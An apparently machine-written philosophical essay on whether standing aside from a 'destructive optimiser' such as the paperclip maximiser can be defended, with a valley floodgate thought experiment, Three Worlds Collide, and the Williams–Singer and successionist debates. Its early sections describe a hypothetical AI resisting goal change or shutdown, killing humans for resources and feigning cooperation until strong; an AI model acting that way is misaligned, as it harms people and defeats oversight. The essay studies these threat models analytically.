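# Standing Aside from Destructive Optimisers: Whether Inaction Can Be Morally Defended

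## Destructive optimisers and the policy of standing aside

A *destructive optimiser* is an agent that pursues its own goal with great skill and whose success would kill people or leave the future nearly worthless by human standards, whether or not it means any harm. The ethics of standing aside concerns people who could hinder such an agent and choose to leave it alone. Some people hold that nobody has the standing to stop one, or that stopping it would do more damage than it prevents. Others find the advice to stand aside appalling. The dispute draws on old arguments about rescue, pacifism, self-defence and tolerance, and on newer writing about artificial intelligence, which supplied its best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

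### What an optimiser is

An optimiser is an agent that steers the world as far as it can towards one goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays gave the subject much of its vocabulary, proposed a way to measure the steering in *Optimization*. Take all the states that some part of the world could be in, and rank them by how well they serve the agent's goal. Then look at the state that actually comes about, and count the states that rank at least as high. The smaller their share of the total, the harder the target was to hit. A logarithm turns that share into bits:

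power = log₂ (all possible states ÷ states at least as good as the outcome)

An agent that lands in the best eighth of the possibilities has exerted three bits of optimisation. Twenty bits are enough to hit a target of one in a million. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do the count exactly outside small, formal domains, so the formula is more an ideal than a practical tool. It is interesting for ethics because it leaves out goodness, feeling and malice, so a mind could score very highly while steering towards something dreadful or merely pointless.

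A later essay, *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system differently, as one that tends to move from many starting points towards a small set of target states despite disturbances. Unlike the bit count, this definition takes disturbances into account. A person trying to stop the system is one such disturbance, and a strong optimiser corrects for small ones, so half-hearted interference may achieve nothing.

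### Why a goal as empty as paperclips can kill

The standard example of an agent indifferent to human values is the *paperclip maximiser*. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. The paperclip maximiser would resist any attempt to change its goal and would turn first the Earth, then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

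LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older wiki entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits the example to Bostrom. The revised entry, *Squiggle Maximizer*, credits an earlier mailing-list message by Yudkowsky. Both say paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as people do about curing cancer or winning wars. The entry was renamed because many readers pictured a factory owner who gave a careless instruction, whereas Yudkowsky says he meant a machine that ends up with a goal its makers never gave it. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but the people in the machine's way are in much the same danger in either case.

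The argument that an agent with a pointless goal could end up killing people relies on two claims from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could want nothing but paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

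A paperclip maximiser can always use more matter and energy to make more paperclips, and no number of paperclips is enough for it. This gives it two reasons to remove humans. Human bodies, farms and cities consist of matter and energy it could use, and humans might switch it off or alter its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky's much-repeated line is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

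Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an optimiser with no particular interest in people would still have a reason to kill them, because living things are fuel. He estimates that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. He gives the figure from memory and says he hasn't checked it for years, but his argument holds as long as the gain is more than zero. Giving an agent a modest goal may not help much. Bostrom considers an agent that wants just 32 paperclips and points out that, if it lost nothing by using resources, it could keep acquiring them to check again and again that it had made 32.

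In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test the convergence claim. He asked what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and to prefer choices that leave less to chance, but he did not think it more likely than not to seek resources or its own survival. If Gallow is right, the step from "powerful agent" to "dangerous agent" is weaker than Bostrom suggests. The result is much less reassuring about the paperclip maximiser, because its goal is not random and every extra tonne of steel serves that goal directly.

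Bostrom allows that the machine might behave well for a long time, so long as cooperation yields more paperclips than conflict. It would stop cooperating once conflict yielded more. A record of peaceful behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it is stronger.

### Two different harms

In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two worries that people often express simply by saying that such an agent has the wrong values. The first is that the agent will kill people, take what belongs to them or overthrow their government. The second is that it will gain enough power to steer the long-run future by its values, leaving almost nothing worth having. We will call these *killing and dispossession* and *a worthless future*.

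The paperclip maximiser threatens both to kill everyone alive and to leave the future without value, which makes the two harms easy to confuse. But an agent might kill everyone alive and then found a civilisation full of friendship and music. Or it might harm nobody, let every living person die of old age in comfort, and fill the rest of the universe with paperclips. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a subtler version of the second outcome, which he calls a false utopia: one that people would now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), imagines a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time.

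Morality and law treat an agent that kills or dispossesses people as an aggressor, and its victims may use force against it that they could not use against a peaceful neighbour. Carlsmith finds it far less clear how ordinary liberal norms apply to an agent that would make the future worthless without violating anyone's rights, though he thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. A defence of leaving the peaceful agent alone may fail for the killer, because leaving the killer alone abandons particular, identifiable people.

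### The valley

Suppose that ten thousand people share a valley with a machine that runs a wire mill, powered by a river turbine it built itself. Engineers who have studied the machine conclude that it is a paperclip maximiser, though they put the chance at one in ten that it is an ordinary factory controller, which will stop once it has filled its orders. If it is a maximiser, it will have other sources of power within a year, and the people will then be unable to stop it from taking the valley apart for materials. For now, they control an old floodgate upstream. Closing it would cut off the turbine's water, with, say, an 80 per cent chance of stopping the machine for good, but it would also flood the lower farms, where about forty people could not get out in time.

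Counting expected deaths is simple here. If the valley leaves the machine alone, nine chances in ten of losing ten thousand people come to 9,000 deaths. Closing the gate costs about forty, plus the cases in which the machine is dangerous and the plan fails, which is roughly 1,800 more. The break-even point is more striking. Closing the gate saves lives on balance so long as

(chance the machine is dangerous) × 0.8 × 10,000 > 40,

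which holds whenever that chance exceeds one in two hundred. Anyone who defends leaving the gate open in this version has to dispute the figures, or deny that expected deaths settle what the valley should do.

Both replies have serious defenders. The economist Bryan Caplan disputed figures of this kind in a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky. He granted that AIs are not automatically nice and that a paperclip maximiser could hurt people without hating them. But he doubted that machines would gain capability very fast, and he thought un-nice AIs were no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A sceptic like him in the valley would accept the engineers' account of the machine's goals but not their account of its future capabilities.

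### What counts as standing aside

*Standing aside* is a policy of neither helping nor hindering an agent although one could hinder it. *Intervention* is any act meant to stop or weaken the agent, from refusing it resources to destroying it. Put together, a person stands aside from a destructive optimiser when:

- she believes, on reasonable evidence, that the agent is probably destructive;
- some intervention with a real chance of success is open to her, alone or with others;
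- she takes no part in any intervention and gives the agent no help;
- she does this by choice, and would do it even if nobody were threatening her.

Ignorance, inability and standing aside look the same from outside, since the gate stays open in each case. A farmer who thinks the mill is an ordinary one may be careless, but she has no policy towards a destructive optimiser because she does not know it is there. If she declines to read the engineers' report to avoid having to decide, she comes much closer to standing aside. A year later, once the machine has its other power sources, no one in the valley can act. Their inability excuses them only from that point on. If they saw this coming and did nothing while the gate still worked, they stood aside then.

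Standing aside is also distinct from tolerating harmless differences. If the machine only ever filled its own yard with paperclips, there would be nothing to hinder, and leaving it alone would be like tolerating a neighbour's odd hobby. Surrender is different too, because it requires a threat. If the machine promises to poison the wells if anyone approaches the gate, those who stay away may badly want to close it, and their defence is duress. Someone who stands aside needs another defence, since she would leave the gate open without any threat.

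The line between standing aside and active help is the least clear. Repairing the turbine is clearly help, but a merchant who has sold the machine steel for years has no neutral option, because he helps it if he keeps selling and intervenes if he stops in order to weaken it. The more a community trades with an optimiser, the more of its members are in his position.

Refusing to act oneself also differs from urging everyone to refuse. Suppose the gate needs twelve people to turn it. A pacifist who will not be one of the twelve, and who tells her neighbours to follow their own consciences, does the valley almost no harm while twelve others are willing. If everyone refuses as she does, the people in the valley die. So a person can consistently refuse without recommending that others do the same, and the charge that urging inaction is itself horrifying applies to the general recommendation. Persuasion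 is also an act. A speaker who talks eleven volunteers out of turning the wheel has changed the outcome more than any single abstainer could.

An imagined objector in *Value is Fragile* recommends standing aside as a general policy. "Let the Future go its own way," he says, because agents quite unlike humans may find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he too would welcome a galaxy of strange creatures with incomprehensible pursuits, but that letting go of the future will not produce one.

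### Whether moral truths depend on anyone's values

The objector's remark raises the question of whether moral truths hold regardless of what anyone values. *Moral realism* is the view that they do. If killing the people of the valley is wrong, realists think it would be wrong even if every mind in the universe approved. *Moral anti-realists* deny this. Some think that moral claims are true only relative to the values of some person or group, others that they express attitudes rather than state facts, and others that there are no moral truths at all.

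Neither moral realism nor anti-realism settles what the valley should do. Realism does not guarantee that a clever enough machine would discover the moral truth and obey it. Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and even if fully grasping them always moves an agent to act, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. If anti-realism is true, no standard stands above both the valley's values and the machine's, so none puts the machine in the right or requires the valley's people to give way. They may still care enough about one another to close the gate. But anti-realism does cast doubt on the idea that the machine is making a mistake, and some people find it harder to use force against an agent they cannot call mistaken.

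In the case considered here, an agent will probably kill people or leave their future without value. They can still stop it, but doing so will cause deaths and may turn out to be a mistake. Can anyone defend leaving it alone, either as a personal refusal or as a policy for everyone?

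## The argument that urging inaction is horrifying

Many people recoil from the advice to stand aside even if they don't yet have an argument against it. A character does so in Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). The officers of a starship have just found aliens that eat their own children. When one officer starts to say that you can't impose human standards on them, another slaps him. She takes him to be recommending that they let the children die, and the recommendation itself outrages her.

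The reasoning behind that slap fits into four premises. This is a reconstruction, since the officer never argues so neatly.

1. The optimiser would destroy almost everything of value.
2. We can lower the chance of this at a smaller moral cost.
3. Whoever can prevent so great a loss at a smaller moral cost must do so.
4. To urge others to leave such a duty undone is itself gravely wrong.

If all four premises are true, anyone who urges us to leave the optimiser alone is doing something gravely wrong. Premise 3 closely resembles the principle the philosopher Peter Singer applied to famine relief in 1972, that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

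There is a small gap between premises 2 and 3, because lowering the chance of a loss isn't the same as preventing it. The obvious repair is to require intervention whenever the expected reduction in loss is greater than the sacrifice, as in the calculation for the valley's floodgate. But the repaired premise is far more demanding than it looks. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it justifies an enormous sacrifice, and Yudkowsky's story ends with people who act on this rule.

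### What happens in *Three Worlds Collide*

Yudkowsky says he wrote the story to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral claims are without appealing to anything outside nature. In the story's future, nobody ever got artificial intelligence to work. A human ship visits the site of a stellar explosion and meets two alien ships there.

The aliens of the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, are crystalline creatures whom the crew call Babyeaters. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one of them at an age when they can already talk. The children run, protest and scream, and the crew later work out that each takes about a month to die, because digestion destroys the brain slowly. The Babyeaters do not do this out of cruelty. Their ancestors began farming before they could feed all their young, tribes that culled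 their children did better, and a parent who showed mercy came to be seen as a traitor. Their word for "good" literally means to eat children. They could have altered themselves to have one child at a time, but they regard the culling as the central truth of life. They also tell stories, have had no war for centuries and do not fire on the humans when they meet.

The crew can't agree on what to do, but apart from one officer's half-finished sentence, hardly anyone aboard questions that baby-eating is wrong. The novelist Peter Watts was therefore not quite right to describe them, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, as wrestling with that intuition.

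The ship's pilot wants to destroy the alien vessel, fetch an army and rescue the children. The Babyeaters, he says, kill ten times as many children each year as they have adults. But rescued children would grow up wanting to eat their own, and if humans altered their genes to limit their births, they would grow up loathing themselves. The Confessor, the officer who guards the crew's sanity, cuts the pilot short for demanding a crusade without saying what it would achieve. The crew can think only of exterminating the species, imprisoning it for ever or letting the children go on dying, and they find all three unacceptable. The loss is vast, as in premise 1, but premise 2 fails, at least at first, because nobody can name a remedy clearly better than the evil.

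Then a stronger species arrives, the Super Happy People, who have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic unhappiness among themselves and feel other creatures' suffering as their own. The crew estimate that the Super Happy People think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. They can't bear what the Babyeaters do, or humans either, because humans could have abolished suffering and chose not to. When Akon, the human leader, protests that his species wants to live this way, their spokeswoman replies that human children never agreed to it. She says that a child in pain only wants the pain to stop, and that she will answer that call even if it takes 65,536 ships.

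Her proposal is oddly fair. The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become conscious. Humans will give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Super Happies will take on art, humour and more complicated pleasures. To compensate the Babyeaters, both humans and Super Happies will have extra infants and eat them before they can feel anything. If the others refuse, the Super Happies will impose the changes anyway. Akon points out that they have offered humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters.

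Yudkowsky published two endings. In the one he calls normal, Akon accepts the aliens' offer. A quarter of his crew kill themselves when they learn its terms, and he suspects that the share on Earth is larger. Many parents kill their children too. The government refuses to publish figures. Everyone else lets the aliens change them, and Akon lives happily from then on.

In the ending he calls true, the Confessor stuns Akon, who would have kept his word, and takes command. The crew fly home and blow up the star Huygens, which cuts the only known route from the aliens to Earth but leaves the Super Happies free to reach the Babyeaters. The explosion kills fifteen billion people. The president of the planet's central clearinghouse demands nine hours, enough to evacuate everyone. The crew allow three hours and forty-one minutes, not enough to evacuate even a tenth of the children. The president's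 own Confessor tells her that any extra chance of the aliens arriving in time outweighs her planet, and stuns her when she threatens to destroy the ship.

The death tolls are closer than they look. If people everywhere killed themselves at the crew's rate, more than fifteen billion would die in the peaceful ending, given a human population of over sixty billion, or four planets like the one at Huygens. Yudkowsky never gives the total. Most of those who die in the peaceful ending at least choose to, though their children don't.

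The refusal to allow nine hours applies the repaired premise, because nearly all the deaths at Huygens come from the hurry. A delay could well have lost everything. In the other ending, an alien ship arrives just after the human one and sends small craft throughout the human network. The crew had no way of knowing this. The Super Happies had said that they would deal with the Babyeaters first, which would take several weeks, and on that schedule a nine-hour delay looks safe. The crew killed billions for an increase in the chance of success that nobody had measured, and may simply have guessed right.

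Yudkowsky had told readers that the second ending would become the true one only if someone first suggested it in the comments. A commenter on the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, did propose blowing up Huygens, assuming that few people lived there and that they could either escape or be considered expendable.

### The symmetry problem

The human case for stopping the Babyeaters is that Babyeater children suffer without having agreed to it, and that humans are strong enough to prevent it. The Super Happies make the same case against humans. If premise 3 applies to anyone who sees a terrible loss and can prevent it, it applies to the Super Happies too, and our duty to stop creatures that horrify us would also justify others in stopping us.

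One commenter on *The Super Happy People* opposed war on the Babyeaters because the next species might be stronger than humans, and asked how we would want it to treat us. The same commenter doubted that humans could win without exterminating the Babyeaters, and noted that countries rarely go to war to stop female circumcision abroad. Another reader questioned whether the two cases match, because humans feel some pull towards a painless life, whereas Babyeaters feel none towards sparing their young. Someone replied that Babyeaters may well dislike suffering too but rank something above it, as humans do when they refuse to abolish pain.

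A moral realist can answer that only the species that is right about the loss has the duty, and the others merely think they do. This restores the logic of premise 3, but it doesn't help Akon much, because every party is sure that it is right.

The Confessor gives a different answer, which fits the anti-realist end of the debate better. He tells Akon that the aliens "are not asking the same question we are". When a human says something should happen, "should" refers to what humans care about on reflection. The Super Happies are doing the super-happy thing, which isn't a duty in our sense and so gives them no permission we have to honour. I think this removes the licence, but it doesn't stop their ships, and a weaker species may still want a rule that stronger ones would keep.

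Such a rule could permit force only against those who kill beings that want to live. Under it, both humans and Super Happies may stop the Babyeaters, but the Super Happies may not rebuild humans for failing to numb a child's broken finger. This breaks the symmetry, and the drawback is reasonable. The rule also protects a peaceful agent who harms nobody and then fills the far future with paperclips, so stopping that agent needs some other justification.

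A paperclip maximiser, though, can't be relied on to follow a rule of this kind, because it cooperates only while that serves its goal. Akon holds his fire because the Babyeaters held theirs, and he appeals to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties each gain by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But holding back from stopping the mill in the valley brings no restraint in return. And closing the gate would only license others to stop *us* if we were about to kill ten thousand people, which most of us can accept.

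### Whether the adviser shares the guilt

Suppose premises 1 to 3 hold in the valley, so that its people have a duty to close the gate. A resident writes to the local newspaper urging everyone to leave it open. Whether her letter is gravely wrong depends a good deal on why she wrote it.

She may think that the engineers have made a mistake and that the machine will stop once it has filled its orders. In that case she is telling her neighbours that they have no duty to act, not urging them to neglect one. If she has studied the report and reasoned honestly, she is much like a doctor who recommends the wrong treatment on good evidence. If she never opened the report, she has been reckless with other people's lives, but her fault is carelessness, and someone who urged closing the gate without reading it would share that fault.

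Or she may accept every figure and still think it wrong to drown forty farmers, because killing is worse than letting die. If she is right, premise 3 is false and the charge against her fails. If she is wrong, she is recommending something terrible, but out of concern for forty people, not indifference to ten thousand.

The charge fits best when someone accepts that the neighbours will die and that the valley ought to save them, but doesn't care. Such people are hard to find. Some readers who commented on *Three Worlds Decide* recommended leaving the Babyeaters alone. One asked why humans should care about crystalline beasts when nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables. This may be callous, but the reader was disputing which creatures matter, and so denying that humans have a duty to intervene.

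Closing the gate saves about 7,160 lives on balance (9,000 expected deaths against roughly 1,840), so a letter that lowers the chance of closing it by a single percentage point adds about seventy-two expected deaths, however kind its author. George Orwell's wartime charge that pacifists in effect helped fascism rests on similar reasoning. But the same reasoning applies to letters that urge action. In one case in ten the machine is harmless, and a letter that persuades people to close the gate then leads to forty farmers drowning for nothing. We don't usually call the author of such a letter a monster. It seems fairer to judge advice as we judge other risky acts, by the evidence the adviser had and the care she took with it.

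The setting in which someone urges inaction matters too. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Likewise, a letter sent in the spring leaves people in the valley time to answer it, but talking volunteers off the wheel on the last night the gate can work is closer to holding the gate open.

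A better reason to doubt premise 4 than kindness to the advocate is that outrage can discourage people from pointing out errors. After the slap, the Confessor tells the officer that violence "doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood". If the people of the valley treat every argument for leaving the gate open as an outrage, someone who has found an error in the engineers' report may keep quiet, and forty people may die as a result. This reason weakens as the deadline approaches. Calling for another month of study is useful when eleven months remain, but when only one remains it amounts to voting for inaction.

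The Babyeaters give an idea of what premise 4 looks like without exceptions. They punish parents who spare their children, and they punish those who fail to punish such parents. One of the human officers suspects that they first took the humans for fellow baby-eaters because the humans hadn't opened fire. Even the Babyeaters softened the rule when they adopted the scientific method. They accepted that a mistake could be reasonable, and stopped killing whole groups for reasoning badly from too little data. But their peace began only after the users of science had killed everybody else, and they still destroy anyone whose dissent they attribute to an inherent flaw, so the exemption protects only dissenters whose errors the majority accepts as honest.

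The pilot, the fiercest crusader on the human ship, draws the line at obstruction. He threatens to burn down anyone who obstructs him, but invites those who lack his resolve to step aside. I would keep a narrower premise 4, that it is gravely wrong to urge others to neglect such a duty when one knows they have it or hasn't troubled to find out. That covers the cynic and the reckless adviser but not the sincere pacifist or the careful sceptic, and most real advocates of standing aside claim to be one of the latter two.

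### What horror can prove

Horror might still count as evidence against the advice, whatever we think of the person who gives it. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended a view of this kind in "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, but he thought that in the most important cases it expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He argued that hardly anyone could give an argument equal to the horror of incest between father and daughter, and that we distrust people who think they can reason that horror away. On his view, if an argument concludes that we should let a machine kill everyone, our horror is a good reason to think that one of its steps is false, even before we find out which.

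Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who writes on emotion and law, argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is a bad guide. It grows out of ideas about contamination and a wish to escape our animal bodies, and majorities have projected it onto Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste. She thinks indignation is a much better guide because it responds to a harm or a wrong and rests on reasons that others can examine.

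Much of the horror at urging inaction is indignation in Nussbaum's sense. The officer who slaps her colleague can say exactly what is wrong: children are dying in agony and don't want to die. Nussbaum's criticism of disgust therefore largely doesn't apply to her. But an emotion based on stated reasons is only as justified as those reasons, which here are premises 1 to 3, so her anger adds no independent support to the argument.

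Kass and Nussbaum would disagree more sharply about one moment in the story. The officers freeze when the Super Happies propose that humans eat infants that have never been conscious, even though nobody would suffer. Akon had just thought a similar arrangement for the Babyeaters rather compassionate. Kass could say that the officers have sensed a real evil they can't yet describe. Nussbaum could say that they are recoiling from flesh and mistaking this for moral insight.

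The story gives reasons both to distrust horror as a moral guide and to trust it. All three species feel horror, and they can't all be detecting the same moral facts. In some Babyeater fiction, the heroes must exterminate monsters who don't eat their children. Yet the story's future humans have legalised rape. Survivors of an earlier age were so appalled that they nearly attempted a coup, and Akon, hearing of it centuries later, thinks they were prudes. Most readers will side with the survivors, who couldn't explain their horror to anyone who lacked their memories.

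Invented cases deserve some suspicion here, because our horror at a fictional species depends partly on how well the author writes. In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a reader named Carl argued that such creatures were very unlikely to evolve, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had first decided he wanted baby-eating aliens and then devised their history. Another reader, commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, noticed that he agreed more with Yudkowsky after the story and took this as a sign of manipulation.

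Horror at a piece of advice is stronger evidence against it if we rarely feel horror at harmless advice. If, to invent some figures, we felt it at 95 per cent of terrible advice and 30 per cent of advice that is merely strange, horror would multiply the odds that the advice is terrible by about three. Someone who had thought it 50 per cent likely to be terrible should then move to about 76 per cent, and someone who had thought it 20 per cent likely should move to about 44. If we shudder at nearly everything strange, the multiplier falls towards one and horror is almost no evidence. Advice about how unfamiliar minds should spend the far future is bound to be strange, whereas advice to let one's neighbours die is familiar, and people have had a long time to learn what it leads to. Horror is therefore much better evidence against leaving the machine to take the valley than against letting unfamiliar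 minds inherit the far future.

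## Whether the end of human values would be a real loss

Premise 1 of the argument against urging inaction is that the optimiser would destroy almost everything of value. Nearly everyone grants this, usually without asking who is doing the valuing. Someone who defends standing aside could agree that we would lose everything we care about but deny that the world would be worse for it, or could hope that something as good would take our place. Neither reply excuses killing anybody, and most people who offer them don't think it does. They concern the claim that the optimiser would leave the long-run future worthless, and the obvious response to that claim is to ask to whom it would be worthless.

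### Which side are you on?

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams took up that retort in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*. Christian humanists thought that humans were important in the scheme of things, and could cite God's choice to become human as support. Williams doesn't believe there is any scheme of things, so he thinks humans can be neither important nor unimportant in it, and the question of their cosmic importance lapses. On his view, someone who looks at the night sky and concludes that our extinction wouldn't matter is still imagining a cosmic point of view from which we are unimportant. He holds that our activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view, and that humans matter a good deal from there.

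Critics call special concern for humans *speciesism*, on the model of racism. Williams thinks people usually justify the two attitudes differently. Racists who have to defend themselves tend to make false claims about intelligence or character. People who hear that somebody is trapped in a burning building send the fire engines because it's a human being, and they offer no further reason.

Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains why Williams thinks the search for a further reason fails. Suppose we say that humans matter more because we have language and culture. We then have to explain why these are better than the astonishing things insects can do. If we answer that we value them, we also value human beings, so the new reason is no better supported than the old one. If we answer that they are simply better, we are again assuming that things have value independently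 of anyone's point of view. Williams puts the same dilemma to philosophers such as Peter Singer, who would replace "human" with a list of properties like rationality and self-awareness.

Williams then imagines visitors from space who are wiser and better than we are. After studying us with goodwill, they conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities or, in a harsher version, removed us altogether. Williams thinks the only question left in deciding whether to go along is whose side we are on. He compares resistance to a small people defending its identity against a neighbour that wants to absorb it. He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. He knows that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties, but he doesn't think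 humans should loathe themselves for this one.

Williams's question of whose side to take is hard because his alien visitors mean well and may be right. People sometimes ask it about the wrong aliens. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post defending animal experiments, describes visitors without morality, who would treat us as a lion treats a gazelle, and moral visitors, who would recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us in peace. It raises Williams's question only for a third sort, malevolent invaders, and there the answer is obvious. The paperclip maximiser is more like the lion. It makes no moral claim on us, so people who resist it don't have to explain why their loyalty should outweigh a better judgement than their own.

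### Singer and Savulescu reply

Singer answered Williams in 2009. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded, well-informed and far-sighted judge could ever conclude that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. If that did happen, though, he thought the courageous thing would be to ignore the tribal instinct and say "I'm on the side that does what is right".

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replied at greater length in 2010. He argues that a racist needn't offer a bogus theory of intelligence and could simply say "because he's white", as Williams's humanist says "because she's human". Belonging to a species is a matter of chromosomes and of who can breed with whom, which Savulescu considers arbitrary. By contrast, he argues, the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we disapprove of it. He asks us to imagine finding out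 that half the human population is made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species can't be what matters to us. He wavers on whether we should resist the aliens. He allows that self-interest might make resistance rational, as it might make it rational for a soldier to desert, but he also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

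Grau thinks the silicon neighbours are no problem for Williams's view. We would go on calling them human, because in ordinary life the word means the kind of creature we are, not a genetic code, and people used it long before anyone had heard of chromosomes. Grau also objects that the example of the deserting soldier doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether someone with an impartial morality could give a *moral* justification for resisting. A deserter doesn't have one.

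Cora Diamond had made a related case in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). We don't eat our dead, even when they died by accident and eating them would harm nobody. Capacities can't explain this, since a corpse has none. Diamond thought that our understanding of what a human being is includes not being food, and that moral argument has to start from understandings like this one. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who sides with Singer here, admits that our funerals are hard to justify if we judge each individual only by its own properties. But he asks whether this should make us doubt the theory or the practice. Grau doubts that argument will ever settle this.

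Teaching notes by the philosopher Ned Hettinger, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, contain a better objection to Williams. Hettinger asks why critics of speciesism must be speaking for the universe, since the judgement that humans are not more important is also a human judgement. Someone who favours humans for their complex culture has given a reason that also applies to animals with culture, and "because it's human" isn't a reason of that kind. This seems right, and Singer could accept it without weakening his position. He would then be a human who cares about suffering wherever it occurs, arguing with another human who puts his own kind first. The aliens would still force us to choose, but between two of our own values.

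Putting one's own kind first need not be a prejudice either. Shelly Kagan has argued for this, but many philosophers found his argument unsatisfactory. Samuel Director defends the same conclusion by a different route in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*.

The two camps hardly differ on the paperclip maximiser. Singer's judge is fair-minded and acts to prevent misery. The machine is not fair-minded and does nothing to prevent misery, and a universe of paperclips contains no happiness or knowledge to make up for what it replaced. The exception is a machine that feels enormous pleasure at every paperclip. A person who counts only pleasure and pain would have to count that pleasure too, and enough of it might outweigh all of ours. Robert Nozick called such a creature a utility monster and used it as an objection to utilitarianism. Williams avoids this problem because he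 could decline to side with the machine.

Williams also suspected that the impartial point of view is more dangerous than its admirers suppose. Many utilitarians describe the right act as the one favoured by an ideal observer who knows everything and cares equally about everybody. Williams thinks that really taking on all the suffering in the world would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who endured it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that this argument works only against people who count suffering and ignore happiness. Grau answers with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if doing so required torturing one baby to death. Alyosha says no, despite all the happiness that world would contain. As Grau admits, refusing to create such a world is different from destroying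 one where people already live, and most of those people want to go on living. Still, if Williams is even partly right, a perfectly impartial mind might itself be a destructive optimiser.

### The case for successors

Successionists hold that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial minds to replace humanity. They have arguments for this beyond the claim that our absence would make no difference to the universe.

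Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from reward, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how the world should run, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

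Patel accepted all four steps and was still worried, which is reasonable, because something inevitable can be bad. Sutton himself says that some of the possible successions would be bad. Inevitability would be an objection to premise 2, that we can lower the chance of the loss, but a weak one while people can still influence which minds take over. The fourth step is also less certain than it sounds if Gallow is right that an agent with randomly chosen desires isn't especially likely to seek resources.

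Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from the four steps. He sees the universe passing through great stages, from dust to stars, to planets with life, and now to designed things. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He thinks we should be proud of this from the point of view of the universe, though Williams thought nobody could take that point of view.

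But Sutton also says that it is *our choice* whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. We can make that choice even if the universe has no point of view, and Williams allowed for it. In his summary of his argument, which the blog Man Without Qualities reposted in 2013, he wrote that we should argue out from what we care about and "consider who might belong with 'us'".

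Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and if we knew that the next generation would be Nazis, we would hesitate to hand them power. Someone living under the tsar in the 1900s might have agreed that Russia needed change and still have wanted to know which change before supporting it. Sutton answered that most people have never controlled nation states or atom bombs, that humanity's record is poor, and that there is something aggressive about insisting that the future go one's own way, since people want different futures and will end up in conflict. He accepted, however, that we might teach AIs good principles as we teach children, and added that change should be voluntary, not imposed. A paperclip maximiser would impose its future on everyone, so it fails Sutton's own condition.

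Whether the end of human values would be a real loss depends a good deal on what counts as "human". Émile P. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, the machine in the valley would count as human, and humanity would not be extinct even if an artificial mind made on Earth killed every one of us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who argue that the far future should guide our present choices, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status. This definition is more careful, but whether the machine counts as human then depends on whether it has that status. People who use different definitions may therefore want opposite things when they say they want to prevent human extinction.

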